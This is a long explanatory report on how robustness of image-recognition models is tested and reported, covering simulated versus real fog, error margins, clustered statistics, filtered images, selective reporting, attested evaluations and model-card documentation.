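Here *J* is a pixel's colour in the clear image, *A* is the colour of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. At a visibility of 150 metres, by the usual definition, *t* is about 5% for an object 150 metres away and 37% for one 50 metres away, so a distant pedestrian fades much more than a near one. The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance, so it covers both equally.

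In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested about 26 models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, sky and so on. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of photos taken in ordinary weather, mostly in German cities. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to other Cityscapes photos. For real conditions, they used ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

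| Simulated condition | Recorded condition | Correlation between the models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average predicts real performance fairly well, and so does simulated snow, even though it looks different from real snow to a person. But simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The poor result for night is easier to explain, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

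*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) concludes from the overall correlation of 0.759 that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. That conclusion goes too far. The correlation uses raw scores, and some of it probably reflects the tendency of better models to do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues subtracted. The correlations for individual conditions are also imprecise, because they are based on only about 26 models, many of them variants of one another. The 95% interval for fog runs from about zero to 0.65, so simulated fog might predict performance in real fog fairly well or not at all. A high overall correlation does not help a buyer who needs to know about fog specifically.

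Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, come closest to a direct test with a detector. They trained three versions of the same detector on up to 270,000 daytime images: one on the clear images, one on the same images with simulated fog of a single density, and one with simulated fog of five densities. Both fog-trained versions did better than the clear-trained one in simulated fog. On 1,140 photos taken in real fog, however, the clear-trained version did best, scoring 0.0653 mAP, compared with 0.0630 for the single-density version and 0.0590 for the mixed-density one. Someone choosing a detector from the simulated-fog results would therefore have picked one that did worse in real fog, though only slightly.

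The error in the level of the detector's score was far larger. The detector trained on a single density scored 0.319 in simulated fog and 0.063 in real fog, about a fifth as much. Not all of that drop is due to the fog, because the real photos also came from a different part of the world and a different camera. But the photos were not impossibly difficult, since a detector trained on some of them scored 0.255 on others. For a regulator, it hardly matters which change caused the drop, because a car can face all three at once. A test that changes only one of them will tend to overstate the detector's performance.

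A simulation that looks more realistic is not necessarily a better test. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy pictures, one from their own simulation and one from an older simulation, and people chose the newer simulation's picture as more realistic 93% of the time. But the two simulations were about equally useful for preparing models for training on real fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range found in real photos. It warns that this does not show whether the models would rank the same way in real weather.

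Software that adds weather to an image can also change what is in the picture. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found altered content in about 10% of the failed fog images, 19% of the failed night images and 28% of the failed snow images. If the software paints over a pedestrian while adding snow, the label is wrong, and a detector that correctly finds no pedestrian is marked as having missed one.

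Simulation can work well when it captures the physical effect that matters to the sensor. Fog weakens a laser pulse and reflects some of it back, which creates points where there is no object. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) models these effects, and training on the simulated scans improved several detectors on scans recorded in dense fog. Although this result is about training rather than testing, it suggests that the simulated fog had something in common with real fog.

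Few images are available for the alternative, testing in real weather. Fog is hard to plan for and keeps people off the streets, so each photo contains fewer pedestrians. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions one established set, Foggy Driving, which has 101 images. That is too few to set a limit, but it would be enough to expose a fivefold error in a simulation. A developer could therefore run the many fine-grained tests on simulated images and use a small recorded set to check whether the results are roughly right.

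None of these comparisons involves medical images. A developer of diagnostic software who reports results on images blurred by software therefore needs separate evidence that those results predict performance on images from another hospital's scanner.

### A separate test for each field, or one for all

Simulated snow and simulated fog differ greatly in how well they predict performance in real conditions, which may be a reason to let each field choose its own tests. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a taxonomy of perturbations for every domain. It would list the problems that can arise with a given use, data and type of model, along with their causes and possible remedies. Developers could look up the relevant tests, and a public repository would keep the methods up to date. Without such guidance, each provider has to work out alone what a general legal duty of robustness requires.

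*Lost in Vagueness* compares tests of two networks that detect disease in images. One team used six kinds of adversarial attack to test a network that finds kidney cancer in tissue slides. Another team trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. The paper takes this as evidence that small differences in context call for different tests, but the two teams may only have been interested in different things. Both kinds of test may be relevant to both networks, since slides also vary between laboratories and someone might tamper with an X-ray as well as a slide.

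Berghoff and colleagues make a better argument, based on where a system is used. A hospital can largely standardise its lighting, positioning and equipment, while a road sign may be wet, crooked, covered in stickers or half in shade. A car therefore needs many weather tests that would be useless for an X-ray program.

The case for a common test is that it would let buyers compare products. *Lost in Vagueness* reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements for all AI systems, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. The Centre also wants those requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses, and the paper reasonably questions whether a few general rules can be that clear.

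If different perturbations rank models in the same order, a common test needs only one of them. The more the rankings differ, the more the test would miss. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked 11 models that plan a car's path from camera images, first on clear scenes and then under nine corruptions. Noise and overexposure changed the order very little. Snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models, and one model rose from seventh place to second. Another fell from sixth to last in both snow and fog. A common test made up of noise and blur would have missed these changes.

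*GWMDriveVLA* treats the reordering as a sign that its corruptions are valid. The reordering shows that the corruptions measure something the clean score does not, but real snow might well rank the models in yet another order. Comparing rankings could also keep a field's list of tests short. *CrowdCC* regards two corruptions as potentially redundant if the models rank similarly under both, so a standards committee could drop one of them and lose little.

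### Limits taken from human vision

After choosing the perturbations, a maker has to decide how severe they should be and what score is good enough. The maker can take the range of severity from the operating conditions. If an emergency brake is supposed to work in visibility as low as 100 metres, its test should include fog of that density but need not include much thicker fog. The required score has to come from an analysis of what a miss would cause, as it did for the SMIRK brake.

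Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, take the limit from people instead. If a change to an image does not affect human judgement, it should not affect the model's either. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose perturbations that could cause a hazard. The researchers used a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, from light sources to the camera. Of 50 available image changes, 45 matched an entry, and they tested eight, including frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression.
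2. Measure how much each altered image has visibly changed, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. A fixed software setting would not do, because brightening a dark picture can help while brightening a bright one hides things.
3. Show people the images for a fifth of a second and ask whether there is a car. About 2,000 people took part.
4. Find the amount of change at which people start to do significantly worse. This was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur.
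5. Test the model on random changes up to that limit. Its accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. In a second version of the requirement, its answers must stay the same, which a tester can check without labels.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the failures were often small. Under Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. The check requires confidence that no performance was lost at all, so even a model that did exactly as well on altered images as on the originals would usually fail. A regulator would probably prefer to allow a small stated loss.

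Some models ranked differently in Hu and colleagues' tests than on the standard corruption benchmarks. On small images with JPEG compression, the model with the best benchmark accuracy was only fifth best of seven by loss of accuracy, but first by stability of its answers. The disagreement does not prove that the benchmark missed a danger, because part of it arises from ranking models by accuracy on the benchmark and by how much accuracy they lose in Hu and colleagues' tests.

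The method gives a reason for the pass mark that an engineer, a hospital manager and an official can all understand, which most robustness reports do not. However, the limit has to be set again for each kind of image. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 on full-size photos and 0.60 on tiny ones. Hu and colleagues also assume that all strengths of a perturbation are equally common, though they note that heavy snow matters less in the tropics. Human vision is sometimes the wrong standard, since a car should not hit anyone even in dense fog at night, when a driver may see nothing. The experiment shows how much software-generated frost a model should tolerate, but not whether a model that tolerates it will also cope with a frozen windscreen.

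### One table, two sites

Even if the tests are perfectly realistic, a buyer cannot judge which model is better without knowing the local weather. Suppose model A errs on 2% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, and model B on 4% and 10%. If a share *q* of the images is foggy, a model's overall error rate is (1 − *q*) times its clear error rate plus *q* times its foggy error rate.

| Share of foggy images | Model A | Model B | Better choice |
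|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.56% | 4.12% | A |
| 20% | 7.6% | 5.2% | B |

A is the better choice for a delivery company in a dry inland town, and B for one on a foggy coast, at least if an error does the same harm in both kinds of weather. The models have equal error rates when about 9% of the images are foggy. Averaging the two conditions amounts to assuming that half the images are foggy, so a report that gave only the average error rates, 16% for A and 7% for B, would lead both companies to choose B.

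The report should therefore give a result for each condition and let readers decide how to weight them. Separate results also help the designer, who can lower the confidence required for a detection in fog if the system can recognise fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates this option and the false alarms it causes. A regulator who approves a car for the whole country can't choose a local share of fog, and may want a separate limit for foggy images however rare they are.

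The report should also state which results come from recorded images and which from simulated ones. Suppose the 30% for model A came from simulated fog and its error rate in real fog is 20%, while B's figure is accurate. The two models would then have the same overall error rate if fog were present about 17% of the time, rather than 9%. A company that encounters fog 12% of the time would calculate error rates of 5.4% for A and 4.7% for B and buy B, although A's real error rate would be 4.2%.

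## How much a reported robustness figure proves

A robustness figure can mislead even if the test conditions were realistic. The developer may have tested too few images, left out the difficult ones, or picked the test on which the model did best. Statistics can show how much a small sample matters, but readers need more than a single percentage to catch the other problems.

### Error margins and the 3/*n* rule

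Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the right answer on 9,700 of 10,000 foggy images. Its pass rate is 97.0%, but another 10,000 images of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for tests of language models, uses the standard formula for this uncertainty:

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], and the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 · SE

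Here *p* is the pass rate, *n* the number of images and SE the standard error. The detector's standard error is 0.17 percentage points and the margin is about ±0.3 points, so the interval runs from 96.7% to 97.3%. Miller recommends printing the standard error and the number of test items with every score.

A regulator that sets a minimum pass rate should compare that minimum with the lower end of the interval. If the minimum were 96.8%, the detector's 97.0% would not be enough. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for medical device makers, describes this kind of comparison and generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores uncertainty.

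The margin covers only the chance variation from which images were picked for the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that developers often confuse. ExecutiveGov summarises them as accuracy on a fixed set of test items and accuracy across a broader population of similar items. The detector's 97.0% is exact for the 10,000 test images, while the ±0.3 points apply to the population from which those images were randomly drawn. If they all came from one city, the interval doesn't show how accurate the detector would be in another city with different streets and cameras.

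If a model passes all 100 of its tests, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Evaluators can instead calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* passes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% after 100 passes and 0.03% after 10,000.

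To show a failure rate of less than one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 million.

Less strict limits can be tested with far fewer images. The SMIRK emergency brake may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If its detector missed 5% in a test, about 460 pedestrians would be enough to bring the whole interval, from 3% to 7%, within the limit. Showing that false positives are within their limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no false positives. Even a small developer can obtain that many labelled photographs, but most developers cannot obtain three million. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce three million in about 83 hours, but consecutive pictures show almost the same scene and are not independent trials.

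### Seventy-five copies of one scene

Perturbation tests have the same problem. If a tester applies ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption and severity to each of 1,000 street scenes, the model card can truthfully report 75,000 tests. But a detector that finds a pedestrian standing in full view will probably find them in most of the 75 copies. If it misses a half-hidden child in one copy, it will probably miss the child in many others.

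The loss depends on the correlation *ρ* between the results for two copies of the same scene. With *m* copies of each scene and *N* tests in total, the results give about as much information as *N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent tests.

| Correlation between copies | Equivalent number of independent tests | Margin around a pass rate of 97.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | ±0.12 points |
| 0.1 | about 8,900 | ±0.35 points |
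| 0.3 | about 3,200 | ±0.59 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | ±1.06 points |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 wipes out almost nine tenths of the apparent sample.

Testers don't have to guess the correlation, because they can calculate a "clustered" standard error from the results. For a large test, the formula that Miller recommends comes to this:

SE = (1/*N*) · √[Σ over scenes (Σ over copies (*s* − *s̄*))²]

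Each result *s* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *s̄* is the average of all results. The tester subtracts the average from every result, adds up the differences within each scene, squares each scene's total and adds the squares. The final sum is larger when copies of a scene tend to pass or fail together, because their differences add up instead of largely cancelling out, as they would if the copies were unrelated.

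Miller's closest example is a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A language model's score had an ordinary standard error of 0.86 points and a clustered standard error of 1.62, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a test with many questions about each reading passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

An easier method is to average the results for each scene and treat the 1,000 averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether language models refer people with mental health symptoms to professional help, rephrases every questionnaire item five times and averages the results within 42 symptom groups. If the groups are equally large, this method gives practically the same answer as Miller's formula, because averages over unrelated copies vary less than averages over correlated ones. A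 tester with perturbed images can therefore use it instead of the formula. The paper wrongly calls the method conservative, on the grounds that it treats all results within a group as perfectly correlated.

The clustered formula can be unreliable when there are few scenes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that intervals of this type fail on small clustered tests and instead recommends a Bayesian method that models the clusters. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random shift in difficulty. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this model, unlike Miller's formula, assumes the same pattern of correlation in every cluster. That assumption looks doubtful for street scenes, because fog hardly affects a pedestrian two metres away but can hide one at 80 metres.

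The same correction applies when a detector passes every test. If it passes 75,000 tests, made by applying 75 perturbations to each of 1,000 scenes, the *n* in the 3/*n* rule should be the number of scenes. The tester can conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of similar scenes would cause a failure under at least one of the 75 perturbations. Using the number of tests as *n* would give an unjustified limit of 0.004%.

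Scenes can be related as well, if they come from the same drive, patient or hospital. The FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements of the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow, and suggests methods for clustered data or the bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the tester repeatedly draws random samples of patients from the test set, with all their images, and measures how much the score varies. The number of hospitals matters even more for predicting how a model will do at a new one. The 158,323 chest X-rays in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study came from three hospital systems, so for this purpose the study has closer to three observations.

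Dependence between two detectors' results can help a designer choose between them. Suppose a second detector passes 96.6% of the same 10,000 foggy images. If only the two totals are available, its deficit of 0.4 points has a margin of ±0.49 points, so it could be due to chance. But both detectors probably struggle with the same images. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to ±0.35 points, and the deficit is unlikely to be due to chance. To calculate this smaller margin, the designer needs the results for each image, or at least the correlation, which Miller wants developers to publish. This doesn't help a regulator who compares one detector with a fixed limit.

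### Images that the model rejects

Many systems first check an image's quality and refuse to process a bad one. The FDA's draft guidance describes two hypothetical phone apps, A and B, that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease. App A rejects more photographs. If the developers score only the accepted photographs, A will probably look better than B, because some of those it rejected were good quality but hard to diagnose.

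The effect can be large. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 1,000 images, and its developer then adds a filter that rejects 250 images, including 150 that the model got wrong.

| Scoring method | Correct answers | Images counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Filter, rejected images left out | 700 | 750 | 93.3% |
| Filter, rejected images counted as failures | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |

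The model is the same in all three rows. If the filter had rejected 250 images at random, it would have removed about 50 errors, and the score would have stayed at 80%.

The FDA recommends checking what share of images the filter rejects and calculating a worst case, which assumes the model would have failed on every rejected image. In this example, the worst case underestimates the model's ability, since the model would have answered correctly on 100 of the rejected images. It may still be the right figure for the product, depending on what happens after a rejection. A phone app can ask for another photograph, and little is lost if the second one works, but if the filter keeps rejecting the same unusual mole, the patient gets no answer.

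SMIRK, an emergency braking system, ignores images that do not resemble its training data. If such an image shows a pedestrian, the car will not brake, and a tester should count the pedestrian as missed because there is no time for a second attempt. Ignoring an image of an empty road does no harm. Both error rates should therefore include the rejected images, which raise the rate of missed pedestrians and lower the rate of ghost braking (braking when nothing is there).

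In a perturbation test, a filter that rejects some images can make a weak system look stable. Suppose the filter rejects 5% of images in light fog and 90% in dense fog, and the model is right on 95% of the remaining images at each density. The robustness curve would be a flat line at 95%. A designer would need a second curve, showing the share of rejected images, to see that the system hardly works in dense fog.

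### Favourable tests and stronger attacks

Developers can publish a flattering figure without falsifying anything. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a detector that would each pass 97% of images in the long run, and tests all of them on the same 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 98% by luck. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Choosing which perturbations to report can produce a bigger gain, because some are easier than others. A developer can report the result for brightness and leave out the one for frosted glass.

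Developers can also tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Networks trained with noisy patches did much better on ImageNet-C, but Mintun and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the improvement remained on corruptions of a different kind. Brown and colleagues' strict rule for defence evaluations is that once developers have had the test data, the evaluator should no longer treat those data as unseen or reuse them. By that rule, ImageNet-C has not been a proper test for years, because anyone can download it.

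Figures for resistance to attack can also be too high because the attacks used in the test were too weak, an error that no confidence interval includes. On 10,000 images, a robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of about ±1 point. Yet 13 of the published models that Croce and Hein retested with stronger attacks lost over 10 points. Using more test images would not have prevented these overestimates.

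Some defences fail only against an adaptive attack, which is one that takes the defence into account. If a developer smooths every image before the model classifies it, an attack that ignores the smoothing will produce fine patterns that the smoothing removes, and the model will seem robust. An attacker who includes the smoothing in the gradient calculation will look for patterns that survive it. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If the defence is a filter that rejects suspicious images, the attacker can search for a change that fools both the model and the filter.

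A model card that reports robust accuracy should state when the testers ran the attacks and whether they adapted them to the defence, because a later attack may lower the figure. Results for corruptions such as fog are less likely to become outdated, because these corruptions are not designed to defeat a particular model, but they can still become less informative if developers tune their models for these tests.

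### Missing settings

Nobody can repeat a test without its settings, yet the EvalEval Coalition finds complete documentation of the setup for only about 3% of the published scores it has collected. Dhar and colleagues also had difficulty gathering consistent details of the tests when they filled in sample EvalCards for three popular models.

Small differences in setup can change an image test considerably. Suppose a tester blurs a picture 1,000 pixels wide over a distance of four pixels, then shrinks it to the 250 pixels that the model accepts. The blur shrinks to one pixel. If the tester shrinks the picture first and then blurs it, the model receives the full four-pixel blur. The tester could truthfully report "blur, four pixels" in either case. For a detector, the result also depends on the confidence threshold and the required overlap between boxes.

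The EvalEval Coalition asks developers to publish the name and version of the test software, the random seeds, the exact part of the dataset used, the metric and its units, and a link to working code. Publishing these details takes little work compared with running the test. It makes selective reporting easier to detect because, if the model is available, another tester can run the same code with the perturbations the developer left out.

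### Withheld tests and outside testers

The obvious remedy for tuning is to keep the test secret. Brown and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can give developers images without labels and score the answers they send back. But the developers still see the images, so they could adapt their next version to them or even have people label the images by hand. It is safer for the evaluator to obtain the model and run the test alone. Holding back some of the corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues propose, would add protection, since a developer can't train on a kind of damage it doesn't know about.

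A public programme of this kind started in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for testing in an isolated environment, on data the developers have never had, with common metrics and scoring. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks, all in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Pedestrian detection and medical diagnosis are not among them, but the same arrangement would work for both.

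Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for wrong labels or finding out whether its fog resembles the fog on their own roads. The evaluator could help by publishing a description of the data and a few samples. Even a secret test becomes less reliable if developers can submit new versions of a model again and again, because they learn a little from each score about which changes helped.

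Outside testers can prevent a developer from selecting favourable tests, but only if the testers choose the tests themselves. A laboratory that depends on developers for its income may also hesitate to publish bad results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside audits currently rely on contracts and manual procedures, and that auditors often have restricted access to the model.

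Readers therefore need to know how the audit was done as well as what it found. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards for this in 2025. An audit card describes the audit rather than the model, including who the auditors were, what they examined and how much access they had. Schnabl and colleagues cite this work as showing gaps in current audits, especially in reproducibility and verification. With an audit card, a regulator would know if a laboratory had tested only the perturbations the developer asked for. But like a model card, an audit card is reliable only if someone fills it in honestly.

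### Results signed by a chip

Attestation replaces some of that trust with a technical check. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, designed a system for model cards that uses a protected area of a processor, called an enclave. The computer's owner can start a program in the enclave but cannot interfere with it. A test works roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads the model, the test images and a measuring program into the enclave.
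2. The enclave calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel or one parameter.
3. The program runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the result.
5. A reader checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, without needing the model or the images.

Laminator can attest robustness measurements. The enclave creates adversarial examples from the developer's own test images, changing each image by at most a stated limit *ε*, and measures the model's accuracy on them. Laminator could also handle fog or blur, since it can attest any measurement written as a Python program.

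The signing itself takes little time. In Duddu and colleagues' experiments, it added at most 0.35% to the running time of an ordinary accuracy test that was already running in an enclave. They did not time the robustness version. Their largest image model had about 15 million parameters and classified 48-by-48-pixel images of faces.

Running the test in an enclave can be far more expensive than running it outside one. Schnabl and colleagues tested a language model with eight billion parameters and paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in an enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics card. They expect graphics cards with built-in protection to cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

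They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on one test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics card. Compression explains part of the gap. The signature on the 51.4% result is valid only for the compressed model. If a carmaker attested a compressed detector but installed the full one, or the reverse, its certificate would be genuine but would not cover the installed model.

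The main advantage of Schnabl and colleagues' design is that it keeps the test images from the developer and the model from the auditor. This would remove a common excuse for refusing an outside test. The auditor agrees the test with the regulator and loads it into the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer loads the model the same way. The enclave then publishes the signed result in a public log. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that after a self-driving car crashes, its operator could prove in court that the car was running the audited model.

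Everyone involved still has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false results. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a result harder to fake, but would also give an attacker more chances to steal the model or the test images.

### Results with a mathematical proof

Zero-knowledge proofs do not need a special chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) convert a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. For each test image, the developer's computer then produces a short proof that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters.

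Checking a proof takes a fraction of a second for a small image classifier, but producing one is slow. Proofs for a network with about 20,000 parameters took 3.1 seconds per image, so the 75,000 perturbed street scenes would take one machine 2.7 days. Proving time grows roughly in line with the number of calculations in the model, and ResNet-50 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as that network. Proving a single step of a small language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. South and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not yet practical for the largest models.

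The developer can publish a proof for every image or combine them into one proof of the overall score. The combined proof keeps the individual answers private, but readers can't break the score down by light level, camera or patient group. A model with a proven overall score of 97% could still fail half the time on one group. A robustness report is therefore much more useful with separate proofs, or at least with one combined proof for each condition.

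### A true number from the wrong test

Both methods prove that a particular model, run on particular data with a particular program, produced the published number. This rules out invented results and altered files, and prevents honest mix-ups between versions. If the developer changes the model, the hash no longer matches, so the developer has to test each update before claiming the old result for it.

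Attestations don't show that the test was a good one. Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct. If the measuring program uses the weak attack that Croce and Hein exposed, the chip will sign a robust accuracy that is far too high. It will also sign a result for a limit *ε* so small that almost any model would pass, or for the 750 images that remain after a filter removes 250. In Laminator, the test images belong to the developer, although a trusted organisation can separately certify that they are suitable. South and colleagues concede that, for now, an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

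A developer could also still report selectively by running 20 attested tests and publishing only one. To prevent that, the regulator or auditor would have to specify the tests in advance and require every run to appear in the public log. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for much the same without the cryptography: a study plan finalized before testing begins, no developer access to the test data, and an explanation of every repeated test.

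Simulated weather can make an attested result useless even if everyone follows these rules. Mohamed and Huang's detector scored about five times as high in simulated fog as in photographs of real fog. An enclave could have signed the higher score, and any auditor could have confirmed it, but it would still have greatly overstated how well the detector works in real fog on the road.

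## Whether model cards are filled in, read and acted on

Sound tests run under realistic conditions help nobody if the developer leaves the results out of the model card, or if decision-makers don't read the card or misread it. These losses multiply. If half of all cards gave a result for dim light, half of buyers read the card and half of those readers understood the figure, the result would inform only one purchase in eight.

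### What developers filled in

Liang and colleagues measured the first of these losses on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), they examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards by keyword for seven standard sections. These are the results for five of them:

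| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Fewer than 7% of all the models therefore had a card with an evaluation section. None of the seven sections was specifically about robustness, so a developer with results for fog or blur would probably have put them under evaluation or limitations. Such results seem to have been rare even there, since only 26.9% of the evaluation sections contained sentences about results, and those sentences tended to give one score for a whole test set.

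The count could be too low because developers use dozens of headings for evaluation, and a keyword search may miss some. The analysis of results worked sentence by sentence, so it may also have missed scores in tables. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues counted any README, the text file that introduces a project, as a model card. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face labels every README "Model Card" without checking its contents.

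Buyers are more likely to choose popular models, so the right-hand column is closer to what they encounter. The cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, but more than half of them had no evaluation section. ImageNet-C alone produces 75 error rates, so a full robustness report would have been too long for most of these cards, and developers would have had to attach it separately.

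Among the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production or was not a clinical diagnostic tool. A hospital should take such a warning seriously, but a developer can write one without testing anything, and the hospital cannot learn from it whether the model would do worse on its scanner than on the developer's.

These figures are four years old and combine all kinds of models. Five months after the count, the site had almost twice as many models. At the time of the count, the share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling. The many missing settings in the EvalEval Coalition's records suggest that reporting was still poor in 2026.

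Bhat and colleagues read a smaller number of cards by hand, including 50 from Hugging Face (20 of them from the 100 most downloaded models) and others from GitHub and companies. They scored each card against a rubric based on Mitchell and colleagues' proposal and concluded that most development teams failed to provide documentation good enough for someone deciding whether to adopt the model. The cards were especially weak in describing how the data were collected, explaining the evaluation statistics, and giving concrete measures on ethics. The first two weaknesses also matter for robustness. Someone who doesn't know where and when the training photos were taken can't guess whether a detector will work at dusk, and readers can easily mistake an unexplained miss rate for a false alarm rate.

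### Getting developers to write more

Automated tools might help get more sections of model cards filled in. Of the 32,111 cards Liang and colleagues counted, only 639 had a section on environmental impact, the section most often missing. In 542 of those, the section apparently came from an automated training tool that inserted the carbon emissions into a standard text. Without such tools, only 97 cards, or 0.3%, would have had the section.

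A training program could add robustness results in the same way, by darkening and blurring the test images and writing the scores into the card. Developers would then have to delete a bad result to hide it, and probably fewer would do that than now leave one out. These tests would take more computation than a carbon estimate because the program would have to run the model again on every altered image. The program also could not supply photographs of real fog, so buyers would get many more of the simulated results whose accuracy is in doubt.

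Bhat and colleagues instead built DocML, an extension for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It prompts developers to fill in the card while working on the model and helps them keep it up to date. In a lab study with 16 participants, those who had the tool adopted better documentation practices and considered ethical questions more deliberately.

That result is promising for developers who leave a heading empty because they forget. It is probably weaker evidence about a company whose detector has just done badly in the dark, because that company knows the heading is empty and has a commercial reason to leave it that way. The sixteen people in the lab did not face that choice because they had no product to sell.

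### An experiment with downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how often people download a model. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had at most 100 words of documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged just under 600 words. The team posted 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. It then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

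The analysis is a standard "difference-in-differences":

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*P* + β₃*TP*

*Y* is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average weekly downloads before the change. *T* is 1 for models with a new card and 0 for the controls, and *P* is 1 for weeks after the change and 0 for weeks before. β₂ is the change in *Y* among the controls, used as the estimate of what would have happened anyway, and β₃ is the additional change in *Y* among the models with new cards.

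| Group | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second week | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | Not significant |

The larger group showed no effect, and the smaller one showed a big effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first group. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls were exposed to the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second group, a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the increase. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether cards affect downloads.

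Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a robustness report works. A card warning that a detector fails at dusk should reduce downloads by rescue services that search at night. If their downloads increased, they would be responding to how thorough the card looked rather than to its contents.

### How people read a card

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues first interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The specialists looked at three documents about a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative: an ordinary model card, a mock-up of an interactive one, and a report from the Robustness Gym toolkit with scores for subgroups of the data. A robustness report for a pedestrian detector might look similar to the toolkit's report.

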